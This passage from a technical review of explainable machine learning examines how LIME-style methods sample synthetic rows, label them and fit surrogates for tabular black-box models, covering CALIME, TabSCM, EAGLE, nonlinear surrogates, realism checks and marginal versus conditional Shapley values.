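2. Fit a probability distribution to each *root*, meaning a column with no arrow pointing to it. The roots are age, income and working hours.
3. Train regression models to predict each dependent column from its causes, in this case education from age.
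4. For each synthetic row, choose some of the roots at random and draw new values for them. The other roots keep the test point's values.
5. Recompute every column that depends on a changed one.
6. Label and weight the rows as LIME does, and fit a lasso regression.

Education therefore never changes unless age does. Cinquini and Guidotti give the example of a 34-year-old whose education level is 6.5 on a numerical scale. If CALIME draws a new age of 32, the regression models give a new education level of 8, a doctorate.

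This result is odd because the customer has become younger but better educated. It makes sense only if 8 is the typical education level at 32 and this customer had less education than is usual at 34. The regression models return the typical value, so the customer's shortfall disappears when the age changes. If the typical level at 34 is 8.1, the customer is 1.6 below it, and keeping that difference would give 6.4 at 32. If the bank refused the loan because of the customer's low education, CALIME removes the reason for the refusal from every row with a new age.

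The cause is GENCDA, the generator inside CALIME, which is described in *Boosting Synthetic Data Generation with Effective Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (Cinquini, Giannotti and Guidotti, 2023). It sets each dependent column to the average prediction of four regression models and adds no random variation. Rows with the same new age therefore all have the same education, which makes it hard for the surrogate to separate the effects of the two columns. CALIME neither adds random variation around the predictions, which would help with this, nor carries over the customer's own difference from the prediction, which would preserve the shortfall.

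### How CALIME finds the arrows

CALIME's discovery method, NCDA, assumes that each column is a function of its causes plus independent noise:

$$x_j = g_j(\text{causes of } x_j) + \nu_j$$

To decide which way the arrow between age and education points, the method first checks that the two are related. It then predicts education from age and tests whether the errors are independent of age. It also predicts age from education and tests whether those errors are independent of education. If the errors are independent in only one direction, it draws the arrow in that direction.

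The test works because a curved relationship produces different patterns of error depending on which variable is predicted. If education rises with age and then levels off, the errors in predicting education from age may be about the same size at every age. But the errors in predicting age from education will be much larger for highly educated people, who could be anywhere between 30 and 70.

Testing every possible graph is feasible only for about seven columns or fewer. NCDA saves time by dividing each column's values into bins and testing only groups of columns whose bins often occur together. With four columns, this reduced the average time from 115 seconds to one second. With five, the full search took more than an hour, while NCDA took about a second.

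Cinquini and colleagues tested NCDA on artificial data from ten known graphs. On average, 91% of the arrows it drew were correct, but it found only 51% of the true ones. A missed arrow can undo CALIME's main advantage. If NCDA misses the arrow from age to education, CALIME treats education as a root, samples it separately from age, and again generates 24-year-olds with doctorates.

NCDA will miss some arrows because of its assumptions. If incomes vary more among educated people, for example, the noise isn't additive, and the errors may depend on the predictor in both directions, in which case NCDA draws no arrow. It also draws none if two columns have a linear relationship with Gaussian noise, because the errors are then independent in both directions. CALIME would sample such columns independently, even if they were strongly correlated.

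CALIME also assumes that no hidden common causes exist. Having wealthy parents may increase both a person's education and their income, but a bank's table rarely records parents' wealth, so NCDA may wrongly draw an arrow between education and income. CALIME further assumes that the way the bank collected its data doesn't distort the relationships and that columns don't influence each other in a loop. It accepts only continuous columns, so it can't use housing type or employment status.

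Within these limits, Cinquini and Guidotti report that their method generates more plausible rows than LIME, with better fidelity on most of their datasets and better stability when explanations use more than four columns.

### What a causal explanation costs

Cinquini and Guidotti report that CALIME takes about ten times as long to run as LIME. The gap was much wider in *ABLE*'s tests, where CALIME averaged 52 to 65 seconds per explanation, depending on the black box, and LIME averaged 0.11 to 0.21 seconds. *ABLE* attributes the difference to causal discovery.

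A bank with many applicants could avoid most of this computing time. The graph, the root distributions and the regression models depend only on the reference table, so the bank could compute them once and reuse them for every explanation. The times in *ABLE* are for producing one explanation from start to finish, so they overstate the time per explanation when these parts are reused for thousands.

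*ABLE* also tested CALIME mostly on data it wasn't designed for. Five of the six tables had categorical columns, and three of those had only categorical columns. Only the breast cancer table had all continuous columns. Converting categories to numbers lets the software run but doesn't make the additive-noise model suitable.

### A causal model for mixed columns

*TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) could remove the restriction to continuous columns. It also starts from a discovered causal graph and generates causes before effects, but it uses a different model for each kind of column. For columns with no causes in the graph, it samples from a smoothed distribution of the observed values if the column is numerical and from the observed frequencies if it is categorical. For the other columns, it trains a diffusion model if the column is continuous and a classifier made of boosted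 decision trees if it is categorical. The diffusion models draw a value at random instead of returning an average, so two customers of the same age can have different incomes.

The resulting rows respect some obvious rules. In the Adult census table, each education category has a matching number. TabSCM never broke this match, whereas CTGAN broke it in 55% of its rows. In a table of 252,000 loan applicants, 7.4% of TabSCM's rows had more work experience than the person's age allows, close to the 7.6% in the real data. Training took 12 seconds to 24 minutes on seven datasets, and an analyst would need to train only once per table.

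Jacob and colleagues present TabSCM as a generator of whole tables. It might also work as a sampler for surrogates, but nobody seems to have tested this. By default, its rows would come from the entire range of customers. Fixing the age at 26 wouldn't make them local, because TabSCM would still draw the columns that don't depend on age from the whole table.

An analyst could instead follow CALIME's procedure, keeping most of the applicant's values, changing a few, and redrawing only the columns that depend on them. Jacob and colleagues also describe a method that keeps what is unusual about an individual by inferring the noise behind that person's values, changing one column and recomputing the rest with the same noise. For the 34-year-old, this should preserve the shortfall in education that CALIME loses. But inferring the noise would take extra work, because an ordinary diffusion model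 adds noise at many steps and a classifier has no explicit noise term.

The sampler would still depend on a correct causal graph. Like CALIME, TabSCM assumes no hidden common causes, and it is sensitive to how the analyst searches for the graph. When Jacob and colleagues varied two settings of one discovery algorithm on a table of telescope measurements, the error in the correlations between columns ranged from 3% to 11%.

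## Labelling the samples and fitting the surrogate

Any sampler supplies only the feature values of the synthetic applicants, so their labels have to come from the black box. This is easy to get wrong with a tabular generative model. A bank's table usually includes an outcome column such as "defaulted", and a generator trained on the whole table fills in that column too. The generated value is a guess about whether such a customer would default, and a surrogate fitted to it would explain the generator instead of the black box. The analyst therefore has to drop the column and query the black box for the labels.

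For classifiers, LIME's documentation specifies a function that takes many rows at once and returns a probability for every class. One batch of queries is therefore enough to explain all the classes, with a separate surrogate for each. *LIMEtree* (2020) instead fits a single regression tree to the probabilities of several classes, so their explanations share the same splits. By default, LIME's software explains only the class numbered 1, which may not be the class the black box predicted.

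### Probabilities or classes

Some black boxes return only a class. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) takes a function that outputs 0 or 1 as its basic setting. Such labels leave out the predicted probability, so applicants with default probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both get the label "refuse".

Hard classes also change the meaning of the coefficients. Suppose the analyst draws Gaussian rows with standard deviation $s$ around the test point, and the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance $\delta$. With many rows, an unweighted least-squares fit to the classes has a slope towards the boundary of

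$$\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The slope is about $0.40/s$ if the test point is on the boundary and $0.0044/s$ if it is three standard deviations away, which is 90 times smaller. The columns keep their correct relative importance, but the size of the coefficients reflects the distance to the boundary.

If the black box returns probabilities, the analyst still has to choose a scale. A linear surrogate fitted directly to probabilities can predict values below 0 or above 1, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two ways to avoid this. One is to fit the surrogate to logits, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can take any value. The other is to pass the surrogate's output through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. With either method, the coefficients are harder to interpret because they no longer give changes in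 probability.

Logits also give great weight to differences between near-certain predictions. A fall in default probability from 0.81 to 0.38 would get the refused applicant a loan, and it changes the logit by 1.94. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by 2.31, though the bank would refuse the loan at either probability. When every tree in a random forest votes the same way, the probability can be exactly 0 or 1, which makes the logit infinite, so the analyst has to cap it. Plain probabilities are usually the better choice for explaining why the model predicted 0.81.

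### When every row gets the same label

If all the labels are identical, least squares sets the intercept to that label and every coefficient to zero. $R^2$ is undefined because the labels have no variance.

A sample can easily contain only one class by chance. If the boundary is three standard deviations away, only 0.13% of Gaussian rows cross it. With 500 rows, about 51% of random seeds would produce no row from the other class and therefore an empty explanation. With 5,000 rows the chance falls to about 0.1%, but the fit then depends on around seven rows from the other class.

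A narrow kernel can also make the surrogate trivial, even when the sampler covers both classes. In an example from *s-LIME* (2022) (a different method from S-LIME), a bandwidth of 0.1 put nearly all the weight on the test point, and the surrogate predicted a constant. A bandwidth of 100 gave a nontrivial explanation. *s-LIME* concludes that the analyst should choose the bandwidth and the sampler together.

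*CLIMAX* (2023) widens the Gaussian until every class appears in the sample, then balances the classes by either repeating rows from the rarer class or fitting a mixture of Gaussians and drawing more rows from it. Repeated rows need no further queries to the black box, but they add no information. Rows drawn from the mixture are new, so the black box must label them, and some may belong to the common class.

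For a rejected applicant far from the decision boundary, the neighbourhood has to be wide enough to include applicants the bank would approve, and the surrogate then describes that whole region. Fitting the surrogate to probabilities, if the black box returns them, often makes such a wide neighbourhood unnecessary.

### How many queries an explanation needs

*CAFÉ* (2025), which presents a method for auditing whether a model has unlearned something, notes that auditors can often reach a deployed model only through an interface that limits the rate of predictions or charges for each one. Its method used between 6,240 and 31,200 queries to audit one target over 240 test rows, or 26 to 130 per row. Explaining the same rows with LIME's default of 5,000 samples per row would take 1.2 million queries.

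An analyst can reuse labels if the sampler draws from the same distribution for every applicant. LIME's default sampler does this, and so does an unconditional generator trained on the whole table. A bank could label one large set of rows and reweight it for each explanation without querying the model again. Samplers that draw only near the test point need new labels for each explanation, although more of their rows are useful.

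There is also a limit on how few queries can work. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat the unknown explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel, which conveys a little information about which columns matter. If $k$ of $d$ columns matter and every set of $k$ is equally likely, identifying the right set takes

$$\log_2\binom{d}{k} \text{ bits}$$

Identifying three columns out of 20 takes about 10 bits, and identifying five out of 75 takes about 24. If each query supplies at most 0.1 bits, the first explanation needs at least 100 queries and the second at least 240. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that when an explanation requires more bits per query than the black box's answers can carry, the probability of error tends to 1 for any method. In their experiments, regressions like LIME's also failed at some query counts where an ideal method would have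 succeeded.

Karakaya and Ercetin analyse explainers that switch columns between the test point's value and a reference value. They treat any curvature in the black box as random noise, which they call a worst case. A deterministic black box may therefore yield more information per query than they estimate, so the thresholds are better used as a guide than as a strict minimum.

### EAGLE: choosing which rows to label

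Generating rows is usually cheap compared with labelling them, so an analyst can generate many and query only the most useful ones. EAGLE does this by estimating how much each row would reduce the uncertainty about the surrogate's coefficients. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (March 2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, ran it as follows:

1. Draw ten rows near the test point and query the black box.
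2. Fit a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each coefficient an estimate and a measure of uncertainty.
3. Draw 1,000 candidate rows and score each one without querying it.
4. Query the ten with the highest scores, refit the regression and return to step 3, until the total reaches 500 queries.

The score comes from the expected information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the coefficients:

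$$\text{gain}(z) = \tfrac12\log\!\big(1 + \pi_x(z)\,z^\top V z\big), \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}$$

$Z$ contains the rows labelled so far and $W$ their kernel weights. $V$ describes the remaining uncertainty, and $z^\top V z$ is large when a candidate differs from the test point in a direction that the earlier rows barely cover.

Take two standardised columns, age and income, measured from the test point. Suppose the earlier rows varied mostly in age, leaving an uncertainty of 0.1 for age and 0.5 for income. With the lime software's kernel and default bandwidth, three candidates compare like this:

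| Candidate | $z^\top V z$ | Kernel weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age differs by 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Income differs by 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Income differs by 3 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

EAGLE would query the second candidate. BayesLIME, an earlier method with the same kind of regression, leaves out the candidate's kernel weight and would favour the third. In a wider table, the kernel does much less to keep EAGLE from choosing distant candidates. With ten columns and the default bandwidth used in the experiments, the product peaks at a distance of about 3.4 if all directions are equally uncertain, which is close to the typical distance of about 3.2 for Gaussian rows with unit variance.

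The black box's predictions don't affect which rows EAGLE picks, because $V$ depends only on the rows and their weights. A proof in the paper's supplement uses this fact. Given the same random candidates, EAGLE would pick the same rows for two different black boxes. An analyst could therefore choose all 500 rows in advance and label them in one batch. But EAGLE can't search for the decision boundary or for places where the surrogate fits badly. An illustration in the paper shows its rows covering both sides of a boundary, but nothing in the scoring rule would cause that.

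Chugh and colleagues tested EAGLE on random forests, with 50 test points per table. They explained each point repeatedly and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the top five columns overlapped between runs. Tilia, one of the methods they compared, uses a decision tree as its surrogate.

| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 |
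| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 |
| Tilia | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.647 |
| DLIME | 0.409 | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 |

EAGLE's comparison with BayesLIME is the most informative because both use the same surrogate, and EAGLE was more stable on all four tables. DLIME's scores are puzzling because it uses no random numbers, so repeated runs on the same data should agree exactly and score 1. Something other than the seed may have changed between runs, or the implementation may have differed from the published method.

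EAGLE also needed fewer queries than BayesLIME on these tables. It took 310 to 390 to reduce uncertainty about the coefficients as much as BayesLIME did with 500, and 70 to 240 to match BayesLIME on how consistently the coefficients keep their signs and ranks. The first result is close to guaranteed, because EAGLE selects rows to reduce that uncertainty. The main experiments don't report fidelity, so they don't show whether the more stable explanations describe the black box better.

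Choosing the rows takes time. With 500 queries on COMPAS, an explanation took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. EAGLE makes sense when queries are slow or costly, but a bank that runs its own model could label thousands of extra rows in the same time.

### What least squares estimates when the black box curves

EAGLE's formula assumes that the black box is linear apart from noise. If the black box is nonlinear, the surrogate's coefficients depend on where the sampled rows lie, no matter how many there are. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) worked out this dependence in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* for a simplified LIME, which draws Gaussian rows around the test point and fits an unweighted linear regression without bins or a penalty.

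Let $a$ be a random row with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With unlimited rows, least squares gives the coefficients

$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

Stein's lemma, a property of Gaussian distributions, says that $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$. Substituting this gives

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$$

Each coefficient is therefore the black box's slope in that column, averaged over the neighbourhood. This holds for any invertible $\Sigma$, so the columns may be correlated. When the model's gradients are available, SmoothGrad computes the same average directly from them.

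Consider the black box

$$f(x) = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^3$$

with the test point at the origin. One can think of $x_1$ as age and $x_2$ as years in the job, both standardised. The output rises gently with age and reacts strongly when the two columns get out of step. Its gradient is

$$\nabla f = \big(1 + 3(x_1-x_2)^2,\; -3(x_1-x_2)^2\big)$$

At the origin this is $(1, 0)$, so a small change in $x_2$ has no effect there.

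Now draw Gaussian rows with standard deviation $s$ in each column and correlation $r$. The average of $(x_1-x_2)^2$ is $2s^2(1-r)$, which gives

$$\beta = \big(1 + 6s^2(1-r),\; -6s^2(1-r)\big)$$

| Sampler | Standard deviation of $x_1-x_2$ | Coefficients | Standard error with 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, $s=1$ | 1.41 | (7, −6) | 0.62 |
| Correlation 0.95, $s=1$ | 0.32 | (1.3, −0.3) | 0.03 |
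| Independent, $s=0.1$ | 0.14 | (1.06, −0.06) | 0.006 |

Solving the regression directly confirms the second line. For $r = 0.95$, the covariances of $f$ with the two columns are 1.015 and 0.935. The first coefficient is $(1.015 - 0.95 \times 0.935)/(1 - 0.95^2) = 1.3$, and the second is $(0.935 - 0.95 \times 1.015)/(1 - 0.95^2) = -0.3$.

A reader of the first sampler's explanation would conclude that $x_2$ matters almost as much as $x_1$. This is accurate as an average over a wide region, but it describes the test point poorly. More queries would only reduce the estimate's variation around $(7, -6)$.

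Correlated rows do better here because this black box curves along $x_1 - x_2$, which they keep small. They would do worse if it curved along $x_1 + x_2$. For $x_1 + (x_1+x_2)^3$, whose gradient at the origin is also $(1, 0)$, independent rows give coefficients of $(7, 6)$ and rows with a correlation of 0.95 give $(12.7, 11.7)$. Rows with a standard deviation of 0.1 give coefficients close to the gradient in both cases.

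Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but it fails when the output jumps. A hard classifier or a random forest has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its average gradient is zero, yet least squares still gives a non-zero coefficient, as in the formula for hard classes above. The theorem also requires Gaussian rows, so it doesn't cover the output of a generator such as CTGAN. Weighting Gaussian rows with a Gaussian kernel is fine, because the effective neighbourhood is still Gaussian.

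Agarwal and colleagues tested small neural networks on data with 2, 11 and 15 columns. Their simplified version of LIME nearly agreed with SmoothGrad after about 100 samples, far fewer than their proofs require. They also proved a limit on how fast the average explanation can change as the test point moves. The limit is the black box's steepest slope divided by $2s$, so the guarantee is weaker for narrow neighbourhoods, where $s$ is small.

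### The price of correlation

Correlated rows make it harder to tell two columns apart. If the surrogate's errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$ and don't depend on the columns, the variance of each estimated coefficient is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n\,s^2\,(1-r^2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of rows. At $r = 0.95$, the factor $1/(1-r^2)$ is about 10. Matching the precision of 500 independent rows would take about 5,100 correlated ones.

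The table above shows no such penalty because the errors were not equally large. The surrogate can fit everything except the cubic term, and the correlation shrinks that term so much that the variance of the errors falls from 48 to 0.006. In a real dataset, much of the error may come from other columns whose spread the sampler leaves unchanged.

If those columns contribute errors with a variance of 1, the standard error of each coefficient would be at least 0.045 with 500 independent rows. At a correlation of 0.95, it would be about 0.14. The coefficient of −0.3 would then be about two standard errors from zero, so $x_2$ could easily look irrelevant with another seed.

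Shrinking the neighbourhood also increases the variance, because $s^2$ is in the denominator. If the errors stay the same, going from $s=1$ to $s=0.1$ multiplies the variance by 100, ten times the increase from correlation. If the black box is smooth and the sampler narrows every column, a straight line fits better and the errors shrink. This usually offsets most of the increase, unless the black box adds random noise to its outputs.

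### Surrogates that can bend

An analyst can use a nonlinear surrogate instead of narrowing the neighbourhood until a linear one fits. A cubic polynomial fitted to the wide, independent rows in the example would recover the black box exactly, including its gradient of $(1, 0)$ at the test point. A cubic has ten coefficients for two columns but 1,771 for 20, which is too many to read and needs at least as many queries, so practical surrogates use more restricted nonlinear forms.

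**Linear model trees.** LMTE grows a tree with a linear or logistic model at each leaf. At each node, the algorithm tries possible splits and keeps the one that most reduces the loss after fitting a model to each side. It can test only a limited number of values per column to save time. The path to the test point's leaf gives the conditions under which the explanation applies, and the leaf's coefficients give the effect of each column under those conditions.

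Lahiri and Edakunni show this with a random forest trained on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. One borrower had opened 24 accounts in the past 24 months and was using 78% of the available credit. The tree placed the borrower in a leaf for people with more than 3.5 new accounts and credit use of at most 81.4%. If credit use rose above 81.4%, the borrower would move to a different leaf, with a noticeably different list of top columns. A single linear surrogate can't show this change because it has only one set of coefficients.

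The leaf's coefficients leave out the effect of crossing the threshold. To find that effect, the reader has to compare the predictions of the two leaves or query the black box on the changed row. The first split also indicates how wide the neighbourhood was. This borrower had opened 24 accounts, but the tree could split at 3.5 only if some synthetic borrowers had opened three or fewer.

A linear model tree also divides the labelled rows among its leaves. In their classification tests, Lahiri and Edakunni allowed four levels of splits and used 500 rows. If such a tree used all 16 leaves equally, each leaf would have about 31 rows, far fewer than the 75 coefficients that a LendingClub model needs. The penalty on large coefficients would then largely determine the fitted values of those coefficients. Even so, when they fitted both surrogates to LIME's own samples, the tree was more faithful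 than LIME's surrogate on all seven datasets, so it improves faithfulness without the new sampler.

**Splines.** HF-LIME combines ball sampling with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which build a curve from *hinge functions*. A hinge function is zero on one side of a value $t$, called the knot, and rises in a straight line on the other:

$$(x-t)_+ = \max(0,\, x-t), \qquad (t-x)_+ = \max(0,\, t-x)$$

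The surrogate is a weighted sum of such functions and, if the user allows it, of their products. For example, it could show that an extra 1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk a lot when income is below 24,000 but hardly at all when it is higher.

To turn the hinges back into one number per column, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and aggregates the contributions of hinges that involve the same column. If aggregating means adding, a column with a perfectly linear effect can get a score of zero. For example, a line with slope 2 that crosses zero at the knot $t$ is $2(x-t)_+ - 2(t-x)_+$, and its coefficients, 2 and −2, add to zero. Reporting the slope of the fitted curve at the test point would avoid this.

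LEMON samples in the same way as HF-LIME but keeps the linear surrogate, so the step from LEMON to HF-LIME isolates the effect of the splines. These are five of the 90 settings, with root-mean-square errors on predicted probabilities:

| Dataset, black box and bandwidth | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, random forest, 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Diabetes, random forest, 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
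| Credit, neural network, 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Wine, neural network, 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer, neural network, LIME's default | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

On average, splines reduced LEMON's error by 32%. They helped consistently with random forests, but for some neural networks they added little or made the fit slightly worse.

The gain from the sampler is less certain because LIME's errors are implausibly large. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5 on probabilities, yet LIME's error reached 0.985. A linear regression fitted and tested on the same region should do at least as well as a constant prediction. LIME's rows may therefore have come from a different region than the test rows, or the two may have used different scales. The comparison doesn't include splines fitted to LIME's rows, which would have helped to locate the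 problem.

**Neural decision trees.** *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* fits an ordinary decision tree to the weighted neighbourhood and rewrites it as a neural network. Each unit in the first layer represents one split and outputs +1 or −1 depending on which side of the threshold the row falls. Each unit in the second layer represents a leaf, and the output layer returns the value of the leaf that the row reaches. The method then replaces each hard threshold with the smooth function $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold, and adjusts the thresholds and leaf values together by gradient descent. This adjustment is needed because smoothing alone made the fit worse in the paper's illustration.

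The smooth version's gradient can serve as the explanation, whereas an ordinary tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. However, the smooth version's paths are only approximate rules. The experiments use $\gamma = 1$, so a value 0.2 above a threshold gives an output of about 0.2 instead of 1. Several leaves then contribute to the prediction, so the path to a single leaf doesn't fully describe how the surrogate computed the prediction.

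The black box in these experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives average $R^2$ on perturbed rows, and adds GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate but changes the sampler:

| Dataset | Linear | Linear, GLIME's sampler | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
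| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On California Housing, nearly all of the improvement came from using a tree, and the neural version added only 0.07. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate fit better than both of the more flexible trees, probably because the network was close to linear around those houses. The paper's definition of fidelity doesn't specify held-out test rows. If the surrogates were scored on the rows they were trained on, the trees had an advantage.

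Averaged over the eight datasets, $R^2$ was 0.51 for the linear surrogate, 0.66 with GLIME's sampler and 0.75 for the neural decision tree. Part of GLIME's gain may come from a narrower neighbourhood that is easier to fit. The experiments don't combine the neural tree with GLIME's sampler. The two gains may overlap, because a nonlinear surrogate benefits less from a neighbourhood in which the black box is nearly linear.

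## Deciding whether the samples should be realistic

Preserving the correlations between columns makes the surrogate match some black boxes more closely and others less closely, as the two cubic examples in the previous section showed. Yet many papers treat realistic rows as an aim in themselves and score samplers on how realistic their rows are, even though each of the usual scores can favour a useless neighbourhood.

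### Four checks and their blind spots

To test CALIME, the sampler that recomputes columns from their causes, Cinquini and Guidotti compared its rows with real ones in four ways.

The simplest check is the average distance from each synthetic row to its most similar real row, with a low average taken to mean plausible rows. A sampler that copies its training data scores zero, even if it copies one customer 5,000 times. Similarly, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) point out in *POMELO*, a study of image explanations, that a sampler can be both local and realistic by returning the original input, so they also require diversity. The distance is also a poor way to detect impossible combinations in wide tables, because a synthetic 21-year-old with 27 years in the job may closely match a real customer in the other 18 of 20 columns.

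Outlier detectors flag rows in sparsely populated regions. Cinquini and Guidotti combined three detectors: one compares the density around a row with the density around its neighbours, one uses the angles between a row and pairs of other rows, and one counts how many random splits it takes to isolate a row. Copies of real rows also pass these tests. If the test point is itself unusual, its true neighbours count as outliers, so a sampler that generates more ordinary rows scores better than one that stays near the test point.

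Column-wise statistics compare the distribution of each column in the synthetic rows with its distribution in the real ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, for example, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Drawing every column independently from its real values passes this test but still produces rows like the 21-year-old with 27 years of service. Cinquini and Guidotti's statistical score averages this measure with two others computed across columns, so it is less likely to miss such rows.

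The last check is to train a classifier to separate real rows from synthetic ones. If its AUC is 0.5, the classifier can't tell them apart, but the result depends on which classifier is used. Suppose two standardised columns have a correlation of 0.95 in the real data and none in the synthetic data. A logistic regression on the two columns can't separate the real rows from the synthetic ones, because both sets have the same averages and it can only draw a straight boundary. Cinquini and Guidotti also used a support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary.

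The last two checks can also fail a realistic neighbourhood because they compare it with the whole table. Realistic neighbours of a 24-year-old applicant are mostly young, so the age column fails the statistical test and a classifier can spot the synthetic rows by their age. A sampler that ignores the applicant avoids this problem. Comparing the synthetic rows with the real rows nearest the applicant would be fairer, if there are enough nearby rows.

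### CALIME against three other samplers

Cinquini and Guidotti compared CALIME with LIME, DLIME and the CTGAN sampler of Saito and colleagues on four datasets. These describe banknotes, red wines, patches of outdoor images (statlog) and breast tumours (wdbc). Each cell gives the average distance to the nearest real row, then the statistical score, and lower is better for both.

| Dataset | LIME | CALIME | CTGAN sampler | DLIME |
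|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.188 / 0.409 | 0.085 / 0.346 | 0.109 / 0.336 | 0.193 / 0.360 |
| Wine-red | 0.234 / 0.518 | 0.092 / 0.287 | 0.213 / 0.106 | 0.207 / 0.173 |
| Statlog | 0.608 / 0.353 | 0.487 / 0.265 | 0.553 / 0.216 | 0.610 / 0.280 |
| Wdbc | 0.340 / 0.460 | 0.298 / 0.250 | 0.338 / 0.380 | 0.393 / 0.521 |

CALIME's rows were closest to real ones on all four datasets, but the CTGAN sampler had the better statistical score on three. CTGAN may have scored better because it learns to match the distribution of the whole table, which the statistical score measures. CALIME's rows may be closer to real ones because it replaces dependent columns with predicted averages, which tends to put rows where the data are dense.

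The CTGAN sampler also beat CALIME on the classifier check for the same three datasets, though it is unclear whether higher or lower scores are better. The paper defines the score as one minus the AUC, which would make higher values better, but marks lower values as better. The published numbers may be reversed.

DLIME's distances are odd because it uses only real rows, which should give distances of zero when measured against themselves. If the comparison used a different part of the data, DLIME's 0.193 is roughly the distance between one real banknote and the next. LIME's rows, at 0.188, would then be about as close to real banknotes as real banknotes are to each other, and CALIME's, at 0.085, would be closer. Publishing the average distance between real rows would show whether this interpretation is right.

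More realistic rows didn't always make the surrogate fit better. On the banknote dataset, the CTGAN sampler beat LIME on all four realism checks, but its surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.643, compared with 0.657 for LIME's.

### Two ways to fill in a missing column

The argument over whether realism is desirable took place mostly in work on *Shapley values*, a rival to LIME's coefficients that comes from game theory. A Shapley value measures how much the expected prediction changes when the value of a column becomes known, averaged over every set of columns that might already be known:

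$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $d$ columns, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the columns in $S$ are known. The black box needs a complete row, so the explanation method has to fill in the other columns. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, can estimate those values by fitting an additive surrogate with weighted least squares, much as LIME does, and it also needs a way to choose which rows to query.

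*Marginal* sampling keeps the known values and takes the rest from a random row of the table. *Conditional* sampling takes the rest from rows that agree with the known values:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $\bar S$ contains the columns outside $S$. If the known value is an age of 24, marginal sampling may add 27 years in the job, while conditional sampling adds the job history of someone aged 24. Other papers call the two versions interventional and observational, or off-manifold and on-manifold. (The *data manifold* is the region where real rows lie.)

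Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined $v(S)$ conditionally but approximated it with the marginal version by assuming independent columns. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that this assumption can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and developed ways to sample conditionally. Later that year, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum replied that $v(S)$ should have been defined marginally in the first place.

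### Answers from outside the data

The argument for realistic samples is that training gives a model no reason to behave sensibly on impossible rows. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested this with an outlier detector in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They generated 10,000 rows with 20 columns. In 99% of the rows, all the columns were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five columns followed the opposite value. An isolation forest separated the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its first five columns the five largest Shapley values.

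Marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal explanations failed because combining columns from different rows creates new outliers, and the detector flagged these made-up rows. LIME's default sampler would do even worse, because if it draws each of the 20 columns independently from quartile bins, all of them agree on the hidden value in only about one in 524,000 rows.

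A regression on Boston house prices shows how large the errors can get. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions that had an $R^2$ of about 0.92 on test data. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, SHAP gave the tax rate a value of 448. The average price in the data is 22.5, so the other columns' values had to add up to about −465. The calculation had used unrealistic houses, and the regression predicted prices near −1,000 for some of them.

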